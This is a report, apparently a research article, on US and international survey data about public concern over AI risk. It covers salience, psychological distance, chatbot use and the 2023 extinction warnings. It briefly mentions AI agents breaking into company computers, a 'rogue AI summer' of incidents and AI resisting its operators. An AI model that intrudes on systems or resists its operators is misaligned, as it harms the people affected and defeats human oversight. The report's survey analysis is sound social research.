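# Does AI risk feel abstract? Everyday AI harms and public support for long-term AI safety

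## What it means for a risk to feel abstract, and how surveys can tell

Researchers have surveyed the public about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2014, and by the autumn of 2026 large majorities of Americans said the technology was dangerous. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults, 38 per cent were very concerned and another 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But few people raise the subject unprompted. For its *Most Important Problem* survey, Gallup asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words, and that autumn about 1 per cent gave an answer that Gallup files under "advancement of computers/technology".

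A popular explanation for the gap is that the danger feels abstract. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and most people struggle to picture one. If that is why AI ranks low among people's priorities, then seeing the harm AI already does (lost jobs, chatbots that hurt children, a data centre nearby) should make people more willing to support efforts to prevent far worse harm. This is hard to establish because "worried about AI" can refer to different harms, and pollsters measure worry in different ways.

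### Which harms

*Everyday harm* is damage from AI that people experience or read about now: job loss, scams, deepfakes (faked pictures, voices or videos of real people), harm to children and higher power bills. *Catastrophic risk* is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or escapes human control, and it includes catastrophes that people cause with AI on purpose. *Existential risk* is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or loses control for good. A survey that asked only about AI acting on its own would miss much of what frightens people. In the Quinnipiac survey, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

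The line between everyday harms and catastrophic risks is not always clear. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the damage may be modest enough to count as an everyday harm, but the break-in is also a small example of a system acting outside human control.

*Long-term AI safety* is research and policy meant to prevent catastrophic risk from more capable AI. The word "long-term" is contentious. It made sense while such AI seemed decades away, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could come as early as 2026. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, and according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that the time had come to pace development. For anyone who shares those expectations, "long-term"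 is inaccurate and makes the work sound as if it could wait. People who doubt that such systems are near, or possible at all, would object just as strongly to a name that called the danger imminent. This report uses the term for the work however soon the risk may arrive. Pollsters would do better to leave "long-term" out of their questions, since it suggests to respondents that the danger is far off before they have given their own view.

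### Four things a survey can measure

*Concern* is how worried people say they are when a survey asks them about a risk. *Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind, and how high it ranks among other issues. An invented sample of 100 people makes the difference plain. An interviewer asks each of them whether AI worries them, and 60 say yes. She then asks each to name the one problem that matters most to the country. Forty say prices, 25 the government, 15 immigration, 10 health care, 9 something else, and one says AI. Nobody has contradicted themselves: the other 59 worried people simply have a bigger worry. (If each of the 60 had ten worries of equal weight and picked one by lot, about six would name AI. So a count of one also means that AI ranks below the typical worry, even among people who have it.)

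Suppose the interviewer returns after a year of bad news, and 75 people now say that AI worries them, but still only one names it as the top problem. Concern has risen 15 points while salience hasn't changed, because the newly worried people care more about other problems, such as rent. Salience could just as easily rise without a change in concern, if five of the original 60 moved AI to the top of their list and nobody new became worried.

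Unlike the invented question, Gallup's real one lets people name several problems, which should raise AI's share. But Gallup has no separate category for AI, and it probably counts a worker who fears automation and answers "jobs" under unemployment. AI's share is also so small that changes are hard to detect. In a poll of 1,000 people, 1 per cent is ten respondents, and a doubling to twenty falls just short of the usual threshold for telling a real change from chance. Some forecasters do expect a large change. In July 2026, the estimate for *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, was that 11.7 per cent of Americans would name AI or technology in January 2028.

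The figures are very different when the pollster supplies a list of issues. For *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the congressional elections that November. AI ranked eleventh, with 44 per cent calling it very important. This is far above the 1 per cent found without a list, partly because a list reminds respondents of the issue and partly because they don't have to choose between issues. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of the issues very important.

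How important an issue appears can depend on which other issues a survey covers. In a survey about AI by the research centre AP-NORC, eight in ten adults said the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Within weeks, AP-NORC asked registered voters about a range of tasks for the next Congress. About four in ten wanted new AI laws among the highest priorities, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living and seven in ten for ending the war with Iran (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). The two AI questions are worded differently, and a person can want AI under control without wanting new laws. Still, a drop by half is roughly what one would expect when people are also asked about other problems.

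*Priority*, in the stricter sense used here, is what people would give up, or vote on, to have a risk dealt with. Pollsters rarely measure it well, since respondents give up nothing by saying how they would vote. In another Quinnipiac survey, covered by the Connecticut public radio station WSHU in *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan asked people what had driven their actual vote. AI came last, at 1 per cent, as he told a webinar described by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Buchanan's figure is closer to behaviour, but it is also limited, because an issue can decide nobody's vote when the candidates hardly differ on it.

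*Support for a policy* is the easiest response to obtain. In Quinnipiac's AI survey, 86 per cent backed independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". But the 53 per cent who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives may not see slower development as a sacrifice. Support also depends on the options offered. A poll by the research firm Public First for Politico, summarised by The Blaze, found 48 per cent in favour of pausing AI development and 31 per cent in favour of continuing it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. Some of the people who favoured a pause in the first poll would presumably have chosen a slowdown in the second.

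Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, distinguish what people think about something from how they feel about it, and note that neither translates directly into what they do. They also looked at a database of some 1,800 survey questions on AI and found that the vast majority dealt with what people think. So there is a great deal of evidence on what people believe about AI, and much less on whether those beliefs affect how they feel or act.

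Nearly all of these figures are American and may not apply elsewhere. Dreksler and colleagues, who drew mainly on American and British surveys, warned against generalising from them. In an international comparison that GZERO Media (2026) described in June, people in the United States and Canada had the most negative views on whether AI would make society better or worse. Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. An explanation for why Americans worry about AI without prioritising it may not apply in a country where most people are not worried.

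### Why a danger can feel far away

Psychologists have offered three ideas that bear on the puzzle, and they pull in different directions.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *availability heuristic* in their paper *Availability* (1973). People using it judge how likely or common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people judged the first position more likely for most of the letters, because it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than words that have it third.

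People have few examples of AI catastrophe to draw on. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, for a story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He could easily imagine self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate and taking his job, but for the larger danger he turned to the film *The Terminator*. Everyday harms would give people like him real cases to recall, but the heuristic doesn't specify what they will take those cases to be examples *of*. Someone who remembers a chatbot that gave a child dreadful advice may raise her estimate of how often chatbots do that without changing her estimate of how likely human extinction is.

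*Psychological distance*, a term from the construal-level theory of Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, is how far away something feels. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) summarises the theory's claim that people think about what they cannot experience directly by forming a mental picture, which becomes more abstract the more distant the thing seems. Distance has four dimensions: place, time, social distance (whether it happens to people like oneself) and likelihood. An AI catastrophe can feel remote on several of these at once, and the wording of a survey question can add to the distance. For example, Quinnipiac asked about "future" systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, which makes the danger sound both later and uncertain.

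Keller and colleagues explain that distance changes the kind of information people use. When a danger feels close, people attend to concrete things such as costs and benefits, and when it feels distant, they fall back on broad values such as political ideology. The theory therefore does not predict that bringing a danger closer will make people act on it. A parent who has come to see AI as a concrete danger might weigh the costs and decide that the answer is a parental lock. Tests of the idea with climate change have given mixed results, which a later section discusses.

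The third idea is Elke Weber's *finite pool of worry*. In a 2006 article on why global warming had not yet scared people, she argued that people have a limited capacity for worry, so as one fear grows, others shrink. She also argued that risks people know only by description stir much less feeling than risks they have experienced. In *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a study of 107 countries and areas, Gallup concluded that day-to-day experiences and perceptions shape national concerns more than outside indicators alone, which fits the second part of her argument. The first part is a problem for anyone who hopes that everyday harms will build support for long-term AI safety. If worry about chatbots uses up some of a parent's capacity, the parent must worry less about something else, which might be catastrophe. It could equally be crime or immigration, in which case AI as a whole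 would take up more of the parent's worry.

Abstractness may also be the wrong explanation, or only part of the right one. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27 per cent of American workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Losing one's job is a concrete worry, yet technology still stands at about 1 per cent on Gallup's open question. Some of those workers' answers are probably counted under unemployment. But people also had prices and a war to worry about that autumn, and these may have outranked AI whether or not it felt abstract. Helplessness may also be part of the explanation. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch said of AI, and a person who feels that way has little reason to put it at the top of a list for politicians.

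### Three predictions and the experiment that would decide

Everyday AI harms could raise people's concern about catastrophic risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. Concern would rise, or *spill over*, if attention to a deepfake scam or a lost job gave people examples of AI harm, made catastrophe feel closer or taught them to distrust the companies involved. It would fall, or be *crowded out*, if people turned their attention to the harm in front of them. (In the AI debate this is called the distraction hypothesis, though the usual complaint there is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.) Concern would stay the same if people regarded a faulty chatbot and a catastrophe as separate subjects.

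An experiment could distinguish between them. The researcher recruits several thousand adults and randomly assigns each to one of three groups. The first reads news reports of everyday AI harms, and the second reads reports of the same length on a neutral topic. The third reads reports that are just as upsetting but unrelated to AI. Bad news of any kind may leave people gloomier about everything, and without the third group the researcher could mistake that gloom for spillover.

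Then everyone answers the same questions. The open question about the country's biggest problem has to come first, before the questionnaire has reminded anyone of AI. The next questions cover concern about catastrophic risk and four aspects of distance (how soon, where, to whom and how likely). To measure priority, the researcher needs a question that forces a choice, and might ask people to divide a fixed sum of public money among hospitals, policing, protection from everyday AI harms and the prevention of an AI catastrophe. Crowding out would mean that the first group gives more to protection from everyday harms and takes the extra money from catastrophe prevention rather than from, say, policing.

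Because people were assigned to groups at random, a difference in answers too large to be chance must come from what they read. The distance questions help explain the difference. If concern rises and the danger also feels closer, that supports the abstractness explanation. If concern rises but the danger feels no closer, the cause was something else. Distrust is an obvious possibility, since 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

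Such an experiment has to be large. Under the usual conventions (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real effect), it needs about 1,500 people in each group to detect a rise in concern from 60 to 65 per cent, and about 2,300 to detect a rise from 1 to 2 per cent on the open question. A small study that finds no difference is therefore very weak evidence for the "unchanged" prediction. Even a large experiment is limited, because reading about a stranger's lost job affects people much less than losing their own, and researchers can't randomly assign people to lose their jobs.

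This is why polls taken before and after a real event remain useful, but they are weak evidence because they can't separate the event's effect from that of everything else that happened in between. Public First interviewed its respondents from 13 to 15 September 2026, while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees and Amodei's call for a slowdown were in the headlines. Had concern been higher than in August, nobody could have known whether the cause was the warnings, a summer of AI incidents, or campaign advertising about data centres. The respondents and the question wording may also differ between polls. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies, which ask comparable samples the same questions over time, as one of the critical gaps in the field.

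A comparison group can help separate the effect of a local event from that of national news. Suppose concern about catastrophic risk rises by ten points in towns where a data centre has just opened and by six points in similar towns without one. National news reached both groups, so it can account for six points, and the remaining four are a fair first estimate of the data centre's effect. This estimate holds only if concern would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the data centres. That is a strong assumption, because developers' reasons for choosing certain towns may also be related to how concern changes there.

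## Chatbots in daily life and the rise in concern

Most of the AI that Americans knowingly deal with is mundane. They ask a chatbot to look something up or tidy an email, and nothing bad happens. Repeated contact might make the dangers of AI feel more real, because people see firsthand what the technology can do and how it goes wrong. It might equally make AI feel as ordinary as a search engine.

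In April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. It estimated that 72 per cent of the public worried only a little or not at all. The later surveys described here used different questions, so they don't show how much that figure has changed.

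### Concern jumped before most people had tried ChatGPT

Since November 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in that first survey to 52 per cent in a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026 (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Chatbot use also rose, from 33 per cent in the summer of 2024 to 49 per cent in a Pew survey of 5,119 adults on 17–23 February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

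Pew changed both questions over time. The 2021 version of the concern question included a short description of what AI programs do. In 2024, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. These changes are probably too small to explain either rise. A bigger limitation is that the concern question is about daily life, not catastrophe, so someone who is tired of AI summaries in search results and someone who fears extinction can give the same answer.

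Use and concern both rose between the first survey and the last, but at different times, which weakens the case for linking them. The table combines the concern series with other Pew figures from Gottfried and colleagues. For questions Pew asked more than once in 2024, the table gives the August figure.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Have heard a lot about AI | Interact with AI at least several times a day | Use ChatGPT |
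| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 26% | 28% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 33% | – | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 40% | 27% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 31% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 48% | 36% | 44% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the start of August 2023. Since then, changes in concern have been within sampling error, while the share of Americans who use ChatGPT has more than doubled.

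Experience with ChatGPT is also a poor explanation for the jump in concern, because only 18 per cent of adults had used it in 2023. For their experience alone to raise national concern by 14 points, nearly four in five of them would have had to become mainly concerned within months, with nobody moving the other way. People did not notice more AI around them either. The share who thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day fell from 28 per cent in December 2022 to 22 per cent in February 2024.

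Far more people had heard about the new chatbots than had tried them, so news is more likely than personal use to have caused the rise in concern. That spring's news included the extinction warnings that the next section discusses. Attitudes abroad shifted at the same time. Ipsos (2026), a polling company that surveys 32 countries about AI every year, found a sudden change between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change since. But hearing about AI doesn't fully explain the rise in concern, because the share of Americans who had heard a lot about it kept rising for two years after concern levelled off.

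Any two things that grow over the same five years will seem to move together if one compares only the first and last years. American rents also rose between 2021 and 2026, but that isn't evidence that higher rents made people wary of AI.

### The exception among young adults

Although the national average has stayed flat, concern has risen sharply among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 42 per cent in 2023 and 55 per cent by June 2026, the first time it had been a majority, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Among those aged 65 and over, the share was 61 per cent in 2023 and 59 per cent by June 2026. Meanwhile, concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47 per cent, which helped to keep the national average flat.

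Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots (two-thirds do), but the timing of their rise in concern also doesn't suggest that chatbot use caused it. Gottfried and colleagues found that ChatGPT use rose over the past year in every age group except this one. Yet concern among under-30s rose by eight points between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, while it fell by five points among people aged 50 to 64, whose ChatGPT use had increased.

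These one-year changes are uncertain. Pew's February survey included 723 people under 30, which gives a margin of error of 4.3 points, and the June survey was smaller. Young people who already used ChatGPT may also have started using it more often or for more important things, which would not show up in a count of users. Jobs are another possible explanation, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce employment rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years.

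### What people fear when they use their own words

The rise in concern about AI may not reflect concern about catastrophic risk. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults from 9–15 June 2025. Pew asked the 57 per cent who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to give the main reason in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27 per cent of this group, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Another 18 per cent mentioned the loss of accurate information, 17 per cent people's ability to control AI, and 11 per cent criminal or other malicious uses.

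The 17 per cent, about one in ten of all adults, gave the answers closest to catastrophic risk, but some of them had something else in mind. One man in his sixties, whom Pew quoted as an example, wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". He was worried about slow legislation, not about an AI system that resists its operators. Far more people call for human control of AI when a pollster brings it up, as eight in ten did in AP-NORC's survey.

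The fear that AI will erode people's abilities does not fit well with the idea that people learn to fear AI from its failures, because people with this fear expect AI to work well. A teacher in the Pew survey worried that children would let AI do the hard parts of learning for them, which they would do only if AI did the work well enough. Half of the adults surveyed thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5 per cent thought it would make them better at it.

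This worry is related to fears of losing control, because a society that has forgotten how to do things for itself would find it harder to switch its machines off. But few people seem to make that connection. Most are worried about the loss of skills itself, such as their children being unable to write an essay.

Gottfried and colleagues also asked people what type of AI comes to mind first. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, while 8 per cent named robots or science fiction. Fewer than one in 200 people named AI agents, which feature in many of the scenarios that worry safety researchers. If the availability heuristic shapes how people judge AI's dangers, the example they are most likely to draw on is a program that waits for a question and answers it.

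In a smaller study in October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking recruited 403 Americans online and showed them descriptions of a fixed set of 16 possible harms in random order. Travis M. reported in *What's scaring people about AI?* that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control caused the most concern. "Superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human abilities, came thirteenth, although participants were told that it could end all life on Earth. Its average score was still above "somewhat concerned", and the scores in the middle of the list were so close that its exact rank means little.

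Some abstract harms worried people more than concrete ones. Surveillance by authoritarian governments ranked third, though it is hardly part of daily life for most Americans. Low-quality AI content, which anyone who uses the internet has seen, ranked just below superintelligence, and unhealthy relationships with chatbots ranked lower still. People seem to weigh how bad a harm would be as well as how easily they can picture it.

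Clearer Thinking also asked participants about their general concern before and after they read all 16 descriptions, some with vivid real cases, such as scammers who cloned a child's voice to get money from a parent. Concern did not rise. This is weak evidence against the view that more examples automatically mean more worry, because there was no comparison group, many participants were concerned from the start, and people who answer the same question twice in one session tend to repeat their first answer.

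### More worried for society than for oneself

Americans consistently expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In the February 2026 survey, 40 per cent thought AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 per cent a positive one. For themselves, 31 per cent expected a negative effect and 23 per cent a positive one. Under-30s were more pessimistic but showed a similar gap, with 48 per cent expecting a negative effect on society and 37 per cent on themselves.

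*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 people conducted on 7–16 October 2025. The share who saw AI as very or extremely risky fell from 48.6 per cent for society to 34.7 per cent for the average American, and then to 24.1 per cent for the respondent personally.

The drop from society to the average American may reflect harms to things that people share, such as elections or trustworthy news. The further drop from the average American to oneself is harder to justify. Some people are less exposed than average, but most of a population can't be, and many respondents probably think that deepfakes will fool other people but not them. Clearer Thinking found the same pattern when it compared each participant's concern about society with their concern about their own life.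 It found that 43 per cent were more concerned about society and only 2.4 per cent were more concerned about themselves.

This is social distance, and it complicates the claim that a danger must feel close before people worry about it, because concern is highest for society, the most remote of the three. A sense of personal safety may help explain why people who are concerned about AI don't make it a priority. Someone who expects the damage to fall on others can be sincerely worried about AI and still vote based on the price of groceries. Years of daily use don't seem to have changed that sense of safety much. By autumn 2025, only about a quarter of Americans saw a high risk to themselves.

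### Whether use calms people or alarms them

People who use chatbots mostly find them helpful. In the February 2026 survey, 30 per cent of all adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent said that chatbots hurt it. Only half of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users reported a benefit and one in ten reported harm. If familiarity calms people, the groups that use chatbots most should be the most relaxed about AI, and some of them are.

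| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect on society | Expect a negative effect on themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 49% | 40% | 31% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 37% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 28% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 24% |
| Men | 50% | 36% | 27% |
| Women | 47% | 43% | 33% |
| Asian Americans | 70% | 24% | 20% |

Across income groups, the Americans who use chatbots more are also more optimistic about AI, but across age groups the heavier users are less optimistic. Men and women use chatbots at nearly the same rate and still disagree about AI, although men are more likely to use them daily. Asian Americans are the heaviest users in the table and the most hopeful, and the difference remains when Gottfried and colleagues account for sex, age, income and education. But being comfortable with chatbots evidently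 doesn't stop people from wanting AI companies to slow down, since about six in ten Asian Americans say that AI is advancing too quickly, much the same as the 63 per cent of all adults who say so.

Gottfried and colleagues' tables of expected effects group people by how much they have heard about AI, not by whether they use it, so they don't allow a direct comparison of users with non-users. People who have heard a lot are more likely than those who have heard a little to expect AI to have a good effect on them (29 against 17 per cent), but 31 per cent of both groups expect a bad one. The difference in positive expectations comes mainly from people who aren't sure, who make up 12 per cent of the first group and 24 per cent of the second. Clearer Thinking found no link between concern and how much people said they knew about AI, though it had very few complete novices or experts to compare.

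Even a clear gap in concern between users and non-users would be hard to interpret, because people choose whether to use chatbots. Six in ten non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason they didn't use them, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next. People who already distrust AI are less likely to use chatbots, so users would be less concerned than non-users even if using a chatbot never changed anyone's mind.

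People also encounter AI without choosing to. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, whether or not they asked for them. Kennedy and colleagues found that 57 per cent felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and that the share who wanted more control had risen from 55 to 61 per cent in a year. AI that people didn't ask for might well feel more threatening than a chatbot they decided to try, and a survey that counts both as "interacting with AI" would not separate the two.

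Seeing AI fail might instead make people more afraid, and the experience is common. In the Wisconsin survey, 53.3 per cent had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74.4 per cent knew that a definitive answer might still be wrong. Only 22.3 per cent agreed that generative AI, which produces text and images, can make the right decisions without human supervision.

People could draw different lessons from such a failure. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a court case may decide that such a system shouldn't be in charge of anything important. He may also decide that something so easily confused will never take over the world, which would make catastrophic risk seem less likely. In the same survey, 41.5 per cent agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, and about a third disagreed. To people who agree, a wrong answer is a fault in a tool,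 like a bad reading from a thermometer.

Eom and colleagues also asked separately about AI in general and generative AI. Fewer people saw a high risk to society from generative AI (40.3 per cent) than from AI in general (48.6 per cent), though the response scales in the published tables have slightly different labels. The survey's description of AI in general mentioned military programs and law enforcement, so respondents may have thought that chatbots matter less than weapons, which would also explain why they expected fewer benefits from generative AI. People might also find generative AI less frightening because it is familiar.

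### Comparisons between countries

If familiarity with AI strongly raised or lowered concern, comparisons between countries should show it, since some populations know far more about AI than others. In the spring of 2025, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and added its American data. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, found that a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50 per cent, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 per cent.

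Awareness doesn't explain these differences well. In Japan 53 per cent had heard a lot about AI and 28 per cent were mainly concerned, while in Brazil 22 per cent had heard a lot and 48 per cent were mainly concerned. Germans had heard slightly more than Americans but were far less worried. Across all 25 countries, the correlation between having heard a lot about AI and being mainly concerned is about 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. With so few countries, that could be chance. Missing answers may also account for some of the correlation. About a quarter of Indians, few of whom had heard much about AI, didn't say whether they were concerned or excited, which lowers India's figure for concern.

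Within countries, the relationship often runs the other way. A companion chapter, *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), reported that in many countries people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39 per cent of them were, compared with 19 per cent of those who had heard a little. People who were online almost constantly also tended to be less concerned. The gap was especially wide in Greece, where 20 per cent of them were mainly concerned, compared with 52 per cent of everyone else.

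Age accounts for at least part of the Greek gap. Young people are generally online more, and only 18 per cent of Greeks under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 59 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Young Greeks and young Americans have both grown up with the internet, yet a majority of young Americans are now worried about AI. Familiarity with technology therefore can't be the whole cause of any change in young Americans' opinions.

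Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to isolate the effect of chatbot use. Pew could do this because its American respondents belong to a standing panel and take its surveys repeatedly. It could compare the change in concern among panel members who started using a chatbot between two surveys with the change among similar members who didn't. But people who start using a chatbot may already be growing more favorable toward AI for other reasons. A better test would give free access to a randomly chosen half of willing non-users and question everyone again six months later. The questions would have to cover catastrophic risk as well as daily life, since using a chatbot could easily reduce someone's concern about one without affecting the other.

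## The extinction warnings of 2023 and how the media carried them

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did so. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before the letter. Early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* counts more than 33,700 signatories and describes them all as experts, though anyone could sign.

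On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, although none of them had signed the March letter. The pause proposed in that letter would have cost their companies money, while the statement committed them to no specific action. People from outside the industry signed too. In the comments on *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, a forum post about the release, one reader was pleased to see the philosopher David Chalmers and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who had said little about the issue before.

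The philosopher Seth Lazar and two technologists, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, replied a day later in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. Their reply was an early version of the charge that extinction talk is a distraction. Governments were more receptive. That November, at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

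### What the press printed

The New York Times reported the May statement as a warning from industry leaders about a "risk of extinction". *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared AI news in general from the six months before ChatGPT's release with that from the six months after it. The study used 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. The period ended on 31 May 2023, so it covers the pause letter but only the first two days of news about the statement.

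The number of articles rose from an average of 132 a month to 842, at about the time that Google searches for AI surged. Some of the rise may be an artefact, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. The share of articles containing language about danger rose much less, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. By these figures, articles with such language rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If the share had not changed, the number would still have reached about 317, so roughly four-fifths of the increase came from the growth in the total number of articles.

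The danger sentences did change. Two people read 200 of them from each period, and both judged that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the rest, AI was often neutral or even the remedy. Much of the shift came from fraud and abuse, including email scams. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to almost 30 per cent. Readers that spring were therefore reading about everyday harms and catastrophe at the same time, often on the same websites, so it is very hard to attribute the rise in concern to either one.

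### Agreement when asked, and answers without a prompt

Three days after the May statement came out, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59 per cent of the public agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. People could evidently agree with a statement about global priorities without worrying much, since 68 per cent worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives only a little or not at all, much the same as in April.

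The same people also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 per cent, but this probably isn't a firm belief, since anyone who took that number seriously would have trouble thinking about much else. The most common answer was about 1 per cent. In the April survey, which offered verbal options and asked about the next 10 and 50 years, about two-thirds had called extinction from AI "not at all likely". The different time periods can explain some of the contrast between the surveys, but people may also choose a moderate-looking percentage when they have no idea.

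An open question gives a better idea of what people think of for themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to make the public aware of such risks, asks people to list the three events they consider most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts how many mention AI, robots or computers. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper summary* describes the first study, in the United States and the Netherlands, and Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) repeats the method in Britain. The latest American figure comes from Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post written after the summer of 2026. ("Xrisk" is short for existential risk.)

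| Date | Country | Survey by | Named AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | United States | Existential Risk Observatory | 7% |
| December 2022 | Netherlands | Existential Risk Observatory | 11% |
| April 2023 | United States | Existential Risk Observatory | 12% |
| April 2024 | United States | Existential Risk Observatory | 15% |
| July–August 2024 | Great Britain | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
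| December 2025 | United States | Existential Risk Observatory | 24% |
| 2026, after the summer | United States | Existential Risk Observatory | 34% |

The often-quoted 7 and 11 per cent come from before either letter, so they don't measure the public's response to the warnings. Between the surveys of April 2023 and April 2024, a period that included the May statement and the Bletchley summit, the American figure rose by three points, well within sampling error for surveys of about 300 people each. It then rose nine points in the 20 months to December 2025, and ten more in less than a year. The post suggests that faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer", which the media covered heavily, may have caused the latest rise.

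He also calls the method rough and places little trust in the 34 per cent figure itself. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and a commenter on the first study pointed out that its users are unusually liberal and educated. British surveys show how much the choice of sample can matter. *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, gives an Existential Risk Observatory figure of 19 per cent for Britain, while Rethink Priorities, which also used Prolific but weighted its 1,452 respondents to match the adult population, found 9 per cent. The true American share may therefore be much lower than 34 per cent. The rise is more reliable than the figure itself, provided that the kind of person who uses Prolific hasn't changed much.

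"Aware" is also a loose word for what the question measures. As readers of Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* objected, someone can know the arguments about AI and still consider three other disasters more likely. A respondent could also list AI while thinking extinction almost impossible. Neither answer shows how important the respondent considers AI compared with rent or health care.

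In the British survey, 58 per cent named climate change, 42 per cent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction and 37 per cent pandemics. When YouGov gave people a list of possible causes in 2023 and let them choose up to three, AI rose to 17 per cent, while climate change fell to 38 per cent. Rethink Priorities notes that people tended to choose only two items from YouGov's list but wrote down three of their own in the British survey. That would lower most of YouGov's figures, but AI's still rose. Perhaps people don't think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or perhaps they think of it but leave it out because it sounds silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list makes them more comfortable choosing it.

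### Why some people rejected the statement

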